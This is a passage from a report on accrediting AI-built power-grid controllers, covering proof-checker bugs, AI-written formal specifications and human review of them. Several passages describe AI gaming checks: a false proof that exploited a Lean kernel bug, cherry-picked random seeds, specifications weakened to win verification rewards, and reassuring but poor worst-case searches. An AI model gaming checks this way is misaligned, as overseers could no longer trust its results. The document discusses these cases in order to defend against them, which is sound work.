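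The same caution applies to any explanation in ordinary language that comes with a certificate. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that the checked Lean proof of OpenAI's result on fluid flow does not correspond to the written proof. A regulator who reads only the explanation may be reading a different argument from the one the checker accepted.

### A false proof that two checkers accepted

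Proof checkers can have bugs too. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, according to which a simple rule for halving and tripling whole numbers always leads to 1. The disproof had no unfinished steps and Lean's kernel accepted it, but it was invalid. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), traced the error to how the kernel handled one kind of definition. The kernel dropped part of the definition before checking it, so an author could put invalid content there undetected. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the exploit to a short proof of "false", from which every other statement follows, including any safety claim about any grid. An audit of axioms would not have caught the exploit, because it needed no extra axiom. Comparator did not stop it either, as the developers acknowledged in the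 Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026).

The disproof also passed a second checker, nanoda, which Chris Bailey had written from scratch in another programming language. Nanoda examined the part that Lean's kernel skipped and should have caught the error, but the version used was a week old and had an unrelated bug that made it accept this kind of hidden nonsense. The current version would have rejected the disproof. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI had seen the public report of nanoda's bug.

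A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its author had carried over that part of the design. Comparing the two checkers' results cannot reveal a shared error like this one. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) records a false proof that both the kernel and nanoda accepted because of another bug, which the developers fixed in August. They believe lean4lean does not have that bug. Adding checkers clearly helps, but no single second checker would have caught every bug.

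The developers' longer-term answer is to prove the checker correct. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Lean has come with four additional checkers since October. One of them, con-leche, has a proof that it can never accept a contradiction, provided that standard set theory is consistent. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote both the checker and the proof under close human supervision, and Lean's official kernel checked the proof. The proof doesn't rule out bugs in the compiler or runtime, so the developers also made a version in a second programming language, whose compiler and runtime are unlikely to have the same bugs.

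*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that mathematicians used con-leche to check an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November. Breitner, who designed con-leche, has not yet seen an AI system exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to. That is reassuring, but an authority that runs several up-to-date checkers does not have to rely on AI systems not exploiting such bugs.

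### Estimates that are correct only in the limit

For a grid with tens of thousands of components, finding a proof in a reasonable time may be impossible for any AI. After feedback on the first version, Dalrymple widened the 2024 plan to allow estimates "with merely asymptotic correctness guarantees" if the method also includes adversarial training. Such an estimate is certain to approach the true probability as computing time grows without limit. Dalrymple and colleagues' definition of guaranteed safe AI also allows asymptotic guarantees.

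Let p be the highest probability that the model allows for a forced power cut within a year. A sound bound is a number u with a proof that p is at most u. An asymptotic estimate is a sequence of numbers that converges to p, with no guarantee about how close any particular number is. Convergence alone guarantees very little, since a program that prints 0 for its first trillion steps and the exact answer from then on is asymptotically correct.

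Some estimates have an error bound for finite computation, which makes them much more useful. If the model is purely probabilistic, and a computer simulates three million independent years and none of them has a power cut, then p is at most about one in a million, at 95% confidence. A computer might be able to simulate that many years.

An AI could still cheat by choosing its random numbers. If p were really two in a million, a clean run of three million years would come up about once in 400 attempts, and the AI could keep trying until it got one and submit only that run. To prevent this, Dalrymple's plan has the AI submit a complete record of the calculation, and the checker confirms that the calculation is valid and that the random numbers came from a public source that nobody controls. The authority would also need to fix the number of simulated years in advance. With these precautions,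 it would not have to trust the AI.

The precautions are not enough where the model lists possibilities without giving them probabilities, because the AI has no distribution to sample from and must search for the worst case instead. Suppose there are 40 yes-or-no uncertainties, such as whether most households in a town charge their cars at six o'clock. They combine in about 1.1 trillion ways, so an AI that tries a billion combinations covers less than a tenth of one percent. Even if it calculates the risk of each one exactly, the highest risk it finds will either equal or understate the true worst case. Trying every combination would eventually find it, but until then the accuracy of the figure depends on which combinations the AI chooses to try.

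If an AI searches badly for a proof, it finds no certificate and the operator loses some time. A bad search for the worst case instead produces a reassuring number, and a checker cannot tell that a better search would have found a disaster, even if every simulation in the record is correct. The trusted base therefore includes the quality of this search, which might be poor because the problem is hard or because the AI's training rewarded it for getting controllers approved.

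Asymptotic methods are still worth using. If the AI finds a combination that causes too many power cuts, anyone can rerun that case and confirm that the controller fails the specification. The AI may also be able to prove that no combination in a large group exceeds a certain risk, so that the combinations in that group don't need to be checked one by one. If such proofs cover every group, they give a sound bound that doesn't depend on the search.

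### How much of the search needs accreditation

If the AI delivers a certificate, the authority does not need to accredit the search. It has to accept the checkers, the axioms and the statement, and confirm that the theorem is about the controller the operator will install. It should also fix the statement before the search begins, so that the AI cannot make its task easier by changing the question. If the AI delivers an estimate with a finite error bound, the authority also has to accept the proof of that bound and the source of the random numbers. If the estimate is only asymptotic, the authority has to judge how well the AI searches, which certificates were supposed to make unnecessary. It would be safer to count such an estimate as a test result.

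Running the checks may require a powerful computer. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem came to 13 million lines, and the mathematician who examined it for Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) ran out of memory and had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores from Anthropic. A regulator should have its own computer so that it doesn't have to trust the applicant for the result.

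People still have to read the statement and the definitions behind it. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state, but a recent AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a vast theorem in algebra, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully. For the grid, the definitions include the entire world model.

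## Specifications written by AI

A proof checker will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. In the grid example, an AI system also writes the statement to be proved, so the operator needs to know whether this specification is faithful to what people asked for. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, define faithfulness as Beh(S) = Beh(R), where R is the requirement in ordinary language, S is the specification, and Beh is the set of behaviours each allows.

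### Four ways to be unfaithful

Suppose someone asks for a program that sorts a list. A faithful specification requires that the items in the output never decrease and that the output contain exactly the items of the input, each the same number of times. Here are four ways to get this specification wrong, with similar mistakes in a specification about power cuts.

| Failure | Sorting a list | Limiting forced power cuts |
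|---|---|---|
| Vacuous | Two items must be in order if each comes before the other | A cut counts only if the controller orders it while switched off |
| Too weak | The output must be in order | A cut counts only if it lasts more than an hour |
| Too strong | Each item must be larger than the one before, and the items must be those of the input | Any loss of power counts, even from a blown fuse in one house |
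| Wrong terms | Names must follow the order of the computer's character codes | "Customer" means a billing account |

A specification for a sorting program can be vacuous, too weak, too strong or written in the wrong terms. The vacuous one applies only when two items each come before the other, which never happens, so every program satisfies it. The weak one doesn't require the output to contain the same items as the input. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) point out in *claimcheck* that a program that ignores its input and returns an empty list then passes, because nothing in an empty list is out of order. The strong one allows no acceptable output for the list 2, 2, so no program can meet it. The one written in the wrong terms puts "Zurich" before "aachen", because capital letters have lower codes than small ones. On the electricity grid, a similar mistake would count a block of 200 flats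 with a single account as one customer.

A vacuous specification allows every behaviour. A weak one allows everything in Beh(R) and more, and a strong one leaves out part of Beh(R). A specification with the wrong terms usually accepts some lists that the user would reject and rejects some that the user would accept. The more a specification assumes, the less it guarantees. For example, a limit on power cuts that applies only in calm weather is a weak specification, even if the limit is strict.

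An overly strong specification tends to be noticed, because the AI can't find a proof and somebody asks why. A vacuous or weak specification makes the proof easier, so nobody has a reason to look, and it gives an AI system a way to succeed without doing the work. Amster and colleagues describe AlphaVerus, a training system whose developers added a step that tries to satisfy each specification with a trivial program, because a model rewarded for verified code will otherwise learn to weaken the specification.

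### A proof of the wrong problem

An AI system has already proved something other than what mathematicians meant. In November 2025 Boris Alexeev, a mathematician at Harmonic, gave the company's AI prover Aristotle problem 124 from an online catalogue of Paul Erdős's problems. Within hours Aristotle found a proof and wrote it in Lean. When Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, asked other Lean users whether this was important, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that someone who knew the problem should first confirm the statement of the problem.

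The fault was in the problem's statement. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who explained that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis. Without it, the problem followed from a known result, though nobody had noticed the connection. The formal version also contained an extra hypothesis that its writers had not intended, but according to *Formal Conjectures* (2026), Aristotle's proof did not rely on it. The proof was valid, but it solved the easier problem and not the one Erdős presumably had in mind.

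*Formal Conjectures* describes a collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, which Google DeepMind runs with outside contributors. The maintainers have fixed 291 statements that failed to capture the intended mathematics, and they classify such errors by where they arise:

- In a translation error, the written problem is clear and the formal version gets it wrong. *Forbidden Sidon subsets of perfect difference sets, featuring a human-assisted proof* (2025) gives an example from Erdős Problem 707, which concerns arithmetic modulo a number v. The Lean version accidentally allowed v to be zero.
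- An underspecified problem leaves something out that the formal version has to settle. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) recounts how an AI proof settled one reading of a vague problem, while nobody was sure that Erdős had meant that reading. A further AI proof two days later resolved the problem.
- In a source error, the written problem is itself not what its author intended, as with Problem 124.

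At least 83% of the 291 errors arose in translation. People wrote the early statements by hand, so AI is not responsible for all of the errors, and every contribution goes through expert review. Translation errors are the easiest kind to find, since a careful reader can compare the two texts, but this comparison doesn't reveal errors in the source. If the grid operator's written policy omits hospitals, a perfect AI translation of it will produce a specification that omits them too.

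### How often AI-written specifications fail

Programming offers more systematic evidence, because researchers can test a specification against programs whose correct behaviour they know. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces COINS, a test built from 164 short programming tasks. For each task, six models received a description and a correct program, and wrote a specification in Rocq, a proof language similar to Lean.

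To pass, a specification first had to compile. An AI prover then had to prove that it accepted every known correct input-output pair, on average 756 per task. The researchers also produced ten wrong outputs per task by breaking the correct program, and the specification failed if the prover could show that it accepted any of them. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was the prover for all the scores below, including those for specifications written by human experts.

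| Author of the specification | Compiled | Accepted first correct case | Passed every stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 78.05% | 60.98% | 28.05% |
| GPT-5 | 67.07% | 46.34% | 15.24% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 59.76% | 45.12% | 14.63% |
| GPT-4o | 14.63% | 12.20% | 4.27% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.51% | 15.24% | 1.83% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 7.93% | 4.27% | 1.22% |
| Human experts | – | 75.61% | 30.49% |

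The last column does not measure the share of faithful specifications, because a single failed proof was enough to fail a specification, and proofs fail for many reasons. Fewer than a third of the human-written specifications passed, although experts had reviewed them carefully. Even if every specification were perfect, a prover that succeeded 99.9% of the time, independently on each case, would prove all 756 cases for fewer than half of the tasks. Among the specifications that compiled, Gemini's passed slightly more often than the experts' (46 of 128, against 50 of 164), though Gemini's may have compiled on easier tasks.

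The last stage of the test may also have been too lenient. For all six models, every specification that accepted all the correct cases also passed the check against wrong ones. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that such specifications are usually precise. But the prover attempted a proof only if it first judged that the specification accepted a wrong output, so a weak specification also passed whenever the prover failed to detect its weakness. COINS ranks the models convincingly, but it does not establish how many of their specifications an authority could use.

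COINS also gave the models a correct program to imitate. An authority cannot do that, since verification is meant to establish whether the program is correct. Wang and colleagues therefore included faulty programs in their study of October 2026, which used 500 correct and 903 faulty C programs from programming contests. They tested GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-pro with extended reasoning switched off. The models received the requirement and the program, but no indication of whether the program was correct. A faithful specification should make verification fail on a faulty program. GPT-5.5 produced a faithful specification for 26.0% of the faulty programs, GPT-5.4-mini for 24.6% and DeepSeek-v4-pro for 24.3%.

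Most of the other specifications had invalid syntax, failed verification for the wrong reason or could not be classified. These waste time but do not certify a faulty program. In 185 of the 2,709 attempts, about 7%, the verifier accepted the faulty program. In 111 of these the specification had copied the program's mistake, and in the other 74 it was too weak to expose it. This matters for the grid, where the same AI might write both the dispatch controller and its specification. The operator could keep the controller's code from the AI that writes the specification, but that may not be enough. When Wang and colleagues had the models work out the expected behaviour from the requirement before seeing the program, the number of faithful specifications rose only from 676 to 680.

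The true figure for GPT-5.5 is probably higher than a quarter. Wang and colleagues classified the specifications with an automatic test, which could not handle 42% of GPT-5.5's valid ones, often because they were complex. In a sample of 50, people judged 15 to be correct, while the automatic test identified only 7.

Even when the programs are correct, a higher verification rate does not necessarily mean better specifications. The three models' specifications passed verification 22.7% of the time when the models saw only the code, and 18.5% when they also saw the requirement. One task defines a diamond of cells that grows step by step and asks for its size. When GPT-5.5 saw the requirement, it wrote a step-by-step definition, and the verifier could not prove that the program matched it. When it saw only the code, it copied the program's formula, 2n(n − 1) + 1, into the specification. The proof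 then succeeded immediately, but it showed only that the program computes its own formula.

Wang and colleagues used 557 of the programs to compare formal specifications with HoarePrompt, in which the model reasons about the code in ordinary language. With GPT-5.5, HoarePrompt reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on correct and faulty programs) of 0.91, while the best formal method reached 0.31. A method got no credit for rejecting a faulty program for the wrong reason, so scores could fall below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Even with this strict scoring, informal reasoning was clearly better at judging whether the programs were correct.

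Two studies from June 2026 used other kinds of specification. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (Fan, Tran and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o on completing the specifications of 303 C functions for VeriFast, a verifier for programs that manipulate memory. Only 31.4% of the results verified, mostly because the models lacked specialist knowledge of the verifier. Each specification includes a contract, which sets out what a function may assume and what it must achieve. When the models received a formal contract, they preserved its meaning about 95% of the time. When they received an English description, they did so 71% of the time, and 13% of the contracts were weaker than the description. Of the 116 weakened contracts in the study, 114 came from English descriptions.

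Fan and colleagues had trouble with the English too. They independently compared each contract with its description before resolving their differences, and the English cases produced more than 275 disagreements. A sentence about acceptable power cuts is unlikely to be easier to interpret than one about a linked list.

*Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (Bisharat, Ortiz et al., 2026) tested 30 models on TLA+, a language for describing systems in which many things happen at once, such as a network of servers. The models had to reconstruct 26 existing specifications from English comments. The researchers then ran a model checker, which explores every state that a finite version of the described system can reach. Under the best of four prompting methods, 8.6% of runs by the 25 open-weight models passed. Among the five commercial models, GPT-5 passed on 7 of the 26 specifications, Claude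 Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 3 each, and GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 on 1 each.

These figures are weak evidence for or against faithfulness. The open-weight models passed nothing under the other three methods, largely because of faults in the test set-up, such as files that the checker could not find. The commercial models used one of those three methods, so their scores may also be too low. A specification can also pass the model checker but describe the wrong system. For example, a specification in which the servers never do anything will rarely break a safety rule.

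The newest model used to write specifications in any of these studies is GPT-5.5, and stronger models have appeared since. Syntax errors are already disappearing. GPT-5, for example, wrote valid TLA+ on all 26 attempts. Faithfulness has improved less visibly. In the study by Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 produced valid syntax for 81% of the faulty programs, against 54% for GPT-5.4-mini, yet the two models' shares of faithful specifications differed by less than two percentage points. The true difference may be larger, because the automatic test could not classify some specifications. A better model will also make fewer translation errors, but it cannot recover a hypothesis that the user forgot and did not hint at.

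### What automatic checks catch

The simplest check is to try a specification on examples. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) calls a specification sound for a set of examples if it accepts every correct pair of input and output. Its completeness is the share of altered, incorrect outputs that it rejects. Correct and incorrect examples are both necessary, because a vacuous specification, which accepts everything, is sound, and an impossible one, which rejects everything, has perfect completeness.

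The weak specification requires only that the output be in order. For the input 3, 1, 2, it accepts the correct output 1, 2, 3, so it is sound for this example. If the tester makes wrong outputs only by shuffling the correct one, the specification rejects all five and its completeness is 100%. If the tester also tries the list "1, 2" and the empty list, the specification accepts both, and its weakness is obvious. The completeness score therefore depends on whether the tester thinks of the right kind of mistake.

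Such a test can catch flaws that expert reviewers miss. Lahiri describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for finding the elements two lists have in common, which expert reviewers had labelled strong. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, but it did not require the result to include every shared element, so an empty list again satisfied it. Testing the specification against altered outputs exposed the gap.

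Examples cannot catch wrong terms if whoever wrote the examples uses the same terms. A tester who tries only lower-case names will never learn that "Zurich" is sorted before "aachen". Examples also don't cover situations that nobody thought to include, and for a power grid those are often the ones that matter.

Deliberate mutation produces the incorrect cases automatically. Yang and colleagues swapped plus and minus signs or reversed comparisons in the correct programs, and also asked an AI to introduce subtler bugs. Engineers can mutate the specification as well. If they replace part of it with something absurd and every program still passes, that part wasn't constraining the programs. In the vacuous sorting specification, "must be in order" could become "must both equal 7" and the same programs would pass. Mutation is therefore good at exposing vacuous and weak specifications, provided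 the missing requirement resembles one of the mutations. Swapping plus and minus in a dispatch controller will not reveal that the specification needs to cover whether a hospital with a private supply is a customer. Mutation also cannot show that a specification is too strong, because a specification that rejects every program also rejects every mutant.

Another approach is to translate the specification back into plain language. In the method that Amster and colleagues call claimcheck, one model describes the specification in English without access to the original request, and a second model compares that description with the request. In one example, the request was to remove the first element of a list, but the specification removed the last element instead. The first model's description included this error, and the second model flagged the mismatch. The request is hidden from the first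 model because a model that has been given the request tends to read it into the specification. When the first model was given the request, the method caught fewer faulty specifications in each of the four languages tested.

Amster and colleagues tested the method on 3,234 pairs of requests and formal statements, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as translator and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge. Averaged over faithful and faulty examples, the method was right 88% to 93% of the time, depending on the language, compared with 80% to 84% for a single model that saw both texts at once. The advantage depends on the judge. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 91% to 95% without translation. A version of the method also added almost nothing once the model had a list of differences to ignore and mistakes to look for. An earlier study by other researchers, which used DeepSeek-V3, found that direct comparison worked better.

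The remaining errors would still be a nuisance for the grid operator. On specifications in Dafny, a language for verified programs, the method missed 5.5% of the faulty examples and wrongly disputed about 8% of the faithful ones. At those rates, a grid specification with 200 clauses, 20 of them faulty, would leave about one fault undetected and produce about 15 false alarms. The real figures would probably be worse, because the test used short statements, most with deliberately planted faults, and in two of the languages more than 80% of the faulty statements asserted the opposite of the original.

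Back-translation is worst at catching terms that are defined wrongly. A formula about "customers" will probably be translated into an English sentence about customers, which will match the request even if the term is defined elsewhere to count billing accounts. To reveal the mismatch, the translator has to expand every definition, and the result may be too long for anyone to compare with the request. Back-translation also doesn't check the request itself, so it would not have flagged Erdős Problem 124.

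Engineers can also ask an AI for several candidate specifications and try to prove them equivalent, meaning that each implies the others. A proof covers every possible input, including any that testers didn't think of. But equivalent specifications can all be wrong, for instance if they all require a sorting program to put its output in order but not to keep the same items. Equivalence to a trusted reference is better evidence, but engineers who have such a reference have little need for the AI's specification.

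Failed proofs are hard to interpret. For 29 tasks, Yang and colleagues had both an AI-written and a human-written specification that had passed every stage. They proved full equivalence for 9. For 3 more they could prove only one direction, but inspection showed that these specifications were also equivalent. For the remaining 17 they found no proof in either direction, which might mean that the specifications differ or only that the prover was not good enough. A counterexample is more useful. If a search finds an output that one candidate accepts and another rejects, at least one of them must be unfaithful, and people can examine the disputed output.

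### Asking people about cases

Lahiri, a researcher at Microsoft, argues that turning intentions into formal statements is now the central difficulty in making AI-written software reliable. AI systems can write large amounts of code, and tools for checking it have matured over decades, but those tools need a specification to check the code against. Engineers have no comparable way to test the specification itself, because "there is no oracle for specification correctness other than the user".

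Lahiri's example is a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The user may want 1, 2, 3, 4, with one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, with every repeated number gone. Both readings have a clear specification and an easy proof. Skill in programming or logic can't settle which one the user wants, so a more capable AI does not by itself remove the problem. This is a good reason to accept, at least for specifications, the premise that there is no independent standard to test them against.

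The AI critics that Dalrymple and colleagues proposed are a partial answer, because they can look for cases where two candidate specifications differ. The user would still have to judge those cases, but this would be much less work. If a request contains 20 independent ambiguities with two readings each, there are about a million possible specifications, but 20 well-chosen questions are enough to identify the right one.

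There is some evidence that this works. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a system that generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs for which their outputs differ, and asks the user which output is right. For a request to find the shared elements of two lists, it might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. A user who answers no has specified that the result should not repeat elements, without reading a formula. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder. The gain is large, but the study was small and used short, self-contained tasks.

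Criticism by AI has also been useful in mathematics. *Formal Conjectures* regularly uses AI provers to try to prove and disprove the statements in its collection. When a prover succeeds, it is usually because the statement was written incorrectly, and a person can find the loophole by reading the proof. A grid operator could similarly ask an AI to design the worst controller that still satisfies the specification. If that controller kept every power cut to fifty minutes, the operator would spot the missing clause more easily than by studying the definition.

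However, AI systems are less dependable as critics of their own work. *AI4SLT* (2026), which reports on a large AI-assisted library of statistical theory in Lean, records three faulty statements that survived repeated rounds of AI self-review. When the AI kept failing to prove them, it proposed ever more drastic rewrites of the proof instead of questioning the statements. A human found the faults by constructing counterexamples, and *AI4SLT* recommends rechecking a statement when attempts to prove it keep failing.

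The search for disagreements is also limited to questions on which the candidates differ. If every candidate treats a billing account as a customer, nobody asks the operator about blocks of flats. Lahiri adds that generating enough different candidates takes a lot of resources for larger tasks. The method Dalrymple and colleagues offer in reply therefore reduces, perhaps greatly, the work that Lahiri says only people can do, but it does not replace the user's judgement or guarantee that the right question comes up.

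Some parts of a specification are also hard to settle by judging individual cases. A grid operator who reads a description of one winter evening can decide whether it contains a forced power cut, but not whether the acceptable risk is one in a million per year or one in a hundred thousand.

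## Review by human experts

The argument that nobody can properly accredit an AI-built model starts from the premise that useful artefacts are too large for people to review. Size is only one of the difficulties, and it is easier to judge after looking at how people cope with a single formula. Suppose the AI writes this clause for the dispatch controller: whenever the load on a power line exceeds 100% of its capacity, the load must fall below 95% within ten minutes. Engineers could write it in signal temporal logic (STL), a notation for conditions on quantities that change over time:

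G(load > 100 → F[0,10](load < 95))

G means "at every moment" and F[0,10] means "at some moment in the next ten minutes".

To review this clause, a reviewer has to read the symbols correctly, predict what behaviour they permit, and notice what they omit. Reading the symbols takes a little training. Predicting the behaviour is harder, because the reviewer has to work out that the clause permits a controller to overload the line for nine minutes, lower the load for a few seconds and overload it again, all day. The clause also omits any limit on how the controller lowers the load, so the controller could cut off the town at the end of the line. A logician might notice the repeated overloads but miss the risk to the town, while a grid engineer might do the reverse.

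### Reading the formal text

The best evidence on reading concerns linear temporal logic (LTL), a simpler relative of STL that describes the order of events without measuring time in minutes. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, asked people with some training in LTL to translate short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas. The students had taken an applied logic course, and most of the researchers worked in formal methods, the field that uses mathematical logic to specify and check systems. The figures are the shares of wrong answers:

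| Group | Formula to English | English to formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers, 2021 | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, 2022 | 24% | 47% |

Reviewers mostly translate formulas into English, which is easier than the reverse. Greenman and colleagues chose questions that had caused trouble in an earlier round, so their error rates probably overstate how often people misread ordinary formulas. But their formulas were about three coloured lights or a toy locomotive, and a clause about a grid would usually be longer and so may be harder to read.

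Some of the mistakes would matter in a world model. In LTL, "x until y" implies that y will eventually happen, but half of the 2021 students and 9 of the 11 in 2022 gave at least one answer that allowed y never to happen. If a grid model has an LTL rule that a line stays disconnected until a crew repairs it, the model includes the assumption that a crew will always come. A reviewer who misreads "until" will miss this assumption and so will not ask what happens if a blizzard keeps crews away.

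Older studies used Z, another specification language. Bollin and a colleague found that students in a specification course correctly interpreted its symbols 89% of the time, logical implications 79% of the time and incomplete operations 63% of the time. In the 1990s, Vinter and colleagues found that computer scientists trained in Z often relied on habits from everyday language instead of logic, especially when a specification referred to familiar things. Short courses helped people read specifications but not interpret them correctly, and years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training.

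### Predicting what a specification permits

The experiment closest to an authority's task took place at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, an American defence research centre. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) first reviewed 25 papers that claimed people could interpret formal specifications. None had tested the claim on anyone but its authors. They then recruited 62 adults, some from the general public and some from formal methods research groups.

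The participants judged specifications for a simple game of capture the flag. A blue team moved around a grid of squares, and had to reach a flag and bring it home without running into red players, who never moved. Each participant saw 30 cases drawn at random from a set of 60. A case consisted of a starting position and an STL specification that limited the plans blue could make. The participant chose one of three answers:

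- The specification is valid, because every plan that satisfies it wins the game.
- It is invalid, because no plan can satisfy it.
- It is invalid, because some plan satisfies it and loses.

Participants had practice questions with feedback and earned more for correct answers. They got 45% right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the 60 specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

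Participants leaned towards answering "valid". They were usually right when the specification was valid and usually wrong when it allowed blue to lose, and both effects were large. Mistaking an invalid specification for a valid one is the worst kind of error for an authority, because it leads to the approval of unsafe specifications. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped once they found it. They found a similar pattern when they reanalysed the part of Greenman's data in which people matched formulas to example sequences. Readers had more trouble with sequences that broke the formula than with those that satisfied it.

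Participants saw each formula in its raw form, as indented English text, or as a decision tree. They preferred the text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so the symbols can't have been the main obstacle. The length of the formula and how deeply its parts were nested also made no significant difference, although there was a slight trend towards more errors on complex formulas.

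People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but the correlation between familiarity and score was only 0.28. An authority would learn very little by asking its reviewers how sure they were. Participants were only very slightly more confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones, and the 13 who knew formal methods well were highly confident whether or not they were right.

The 45% may not hold for grid engineers. The game was new to everyone, 13 experts are too few for firm conclusions about experts, and nobody had software to help, although professionals who use formal methods rarely check specifications by hand. Siu and colleagues decline to predict how people would perform in real validation work. But the task was probably easier than real validation in two ways, since the specifications had only 17 to 49 symbols and the participants knew exactly what counted as winning.

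That last advantage also means that a computer could have answered every question. If people can state formally what they want, a prover can check whether a specification guarantees it, so nobody has to predict this by eye. An authority needs human judgement when nobody has a complete formal statement of what people want. A reviewer must then work out what the specification permits and decide whether that is acceptable.

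The same laboratory later tried to improve the results through training. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, gave 55 people a similar game with only two answers, valid and invalid. Each person in one group simply judged ten specifications. Two other groups had to support each answer with examples: three winning routes that satisfied the specification if they answered "valid", or one losing route that satisfied it if they answered "invalid". The software also showed one of these two groups whether its routes satisfied the specification.

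Overall accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points, and the three groups did not differ significantly. Guessing between two answers gives about 50%, so this is a smaller improvement on the earlier 45% than it seems. The formulas were also longer than before, at 43 to 97 symbols. Participants who received feedback could give up after three failed attempts, and the researchers then counted their guess as wrong, which may have hidden some of the benefit of feedback.

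Producing examples may have helped so little because three winning routes prove nothing about the thousands of others, and the specification is invalid if even one of those loses. A person who can't think of the losing route can usually still find three winning ones, and will then approve the specification on what looks like evidence.

### Noticing what is missing

None of these experiments directly tested whether reviewers notice omissions. The game had a complete set of rules, so participants could in principle derive every constraint that a specification lacked. Nobody has such a set for a power grid, so to notice that a model omits ice storms, a reviewer has to know about them and think of them unprompted.

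Skill in logic is of limited use here, so the right reviewer may be someone who can't read the formulas. Before showing experienced grid engineers the model, an authority could ask them to list the events that worry them most, then check whether the model can represent each one. The order matters because people who have seen the model's list of failures will tend to think in its terms.

A written list of assumptions also helps reviewers. If the model's author has to state that gas supply to the power stations never fails, an engineer can object in seconds. An AI may be good at compiling such lists, since it can go through every definition and ask what would make it false. But the list will contain only the assumptions its author thought of, and if it is long, reviewers may overlook a bad one.

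### Giving people an easier task

An operator who cannot read a specification can still look at a timeline of one evening on the grid and decide whether the controller behaved acceptably. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) presents a method that uses such judgments and never requires the person to read a formula.

The software starts with every formula up to a certain size and discards those that conflict with the person's answers so far. It then takes two of the remaining formulas and looks for a sequence of events that one accepts and the other rejects. If none exists, the formulas are equivalent and the software drops one. Otherwise, the person says whether the sequence is acceptable, and the answer eliminates at least one formula.

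In their example, a robot picks up objects and delivers them. The user wants every pickup to lead to a delivery, with no second pickup in between. At one stage the software considers a formula that requires only that a delivery follow every pickup. It shows the user the sequence "pickup, pickup, delivery", which this formula allows. The user rejects the sequence, so the software discards the formula. The software finds the right formula after 16 judgements, helped by one remark from the user that a delivery should follow each pickup.

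Roy and Huang tested the method on 36 target formulas. When it compared all remaining candidates, it always found a formula equivalent to the target among as many as 5.1 million candidates. It needed 16.2 judgements on average when any sequence of events was possible, and 12.5 when a simulated environment ruled some out. These averages include judgements on an initial sample of up to ten sequences that the software did not choose for their usefulness.

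The "person" in these tests was a program that knew the target and never made mistakes. One wrong answer would permanently eliminate the right formula. If a real person judged each sequence correctly 95% of the time, the chance of 16 correct answers in a row would be 44%, so a practical version would have to ask some questions twice. Incorrect hints also reduced the success rate, from 100% to between 54% and 74%, when the software used them to narrow the search. They did no harm when it used them only to choose which formulas to compare first.

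The formulas were also very small, with at most seven symbols by the paper's count. Each extra symbol multiplied the number of candidates by roughly six to ten, so this version can't be used on a long clause. The vocabulary must also include the relevant events. If the available events are "pickup" and "delivery", the software will never produce a question about whether the robot may run over someone's foot.

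Carefully chosen questions are still much better than random ones. Roy and Huang also tried a shortcut that sometimes stopped at the wrong formula, and checked its results on random sequences. In the simulated environments, 60 random checks exposed only 3 of 135 wrong formulas, because the wrong and right formulas differed only in situations that rarely arose by chance. By their equation, 60 judgements without a disagreement give 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 5%, which is far above one in a million.

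Some evidence suggests that people benefit from a task like this. In the small study of TiCoder that Lahiri describes, professional developers judged code far more accurately when software chose the revealing examples. In Hurley's experiment, people had to find the examples themselves, which may be why the task helped less. Computers are good at searching for counterexamples (behaviours that the specification permits but nobody wants), but not at deciding whether anybody wants a given behaviour.

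Engineers already use simpler tools of this kind. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes writing STL formulas for dangerous traffic situations with the help of STL Debugger, a program that generated examples of what each draft formula allowed. The paper reports that the program often revealed gaps between a formula and its intended meaning, even for people with a background in logic. This is the users' own testimony, not a controlled test, but it fits the other evidence.

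### Dividing the work between people and models

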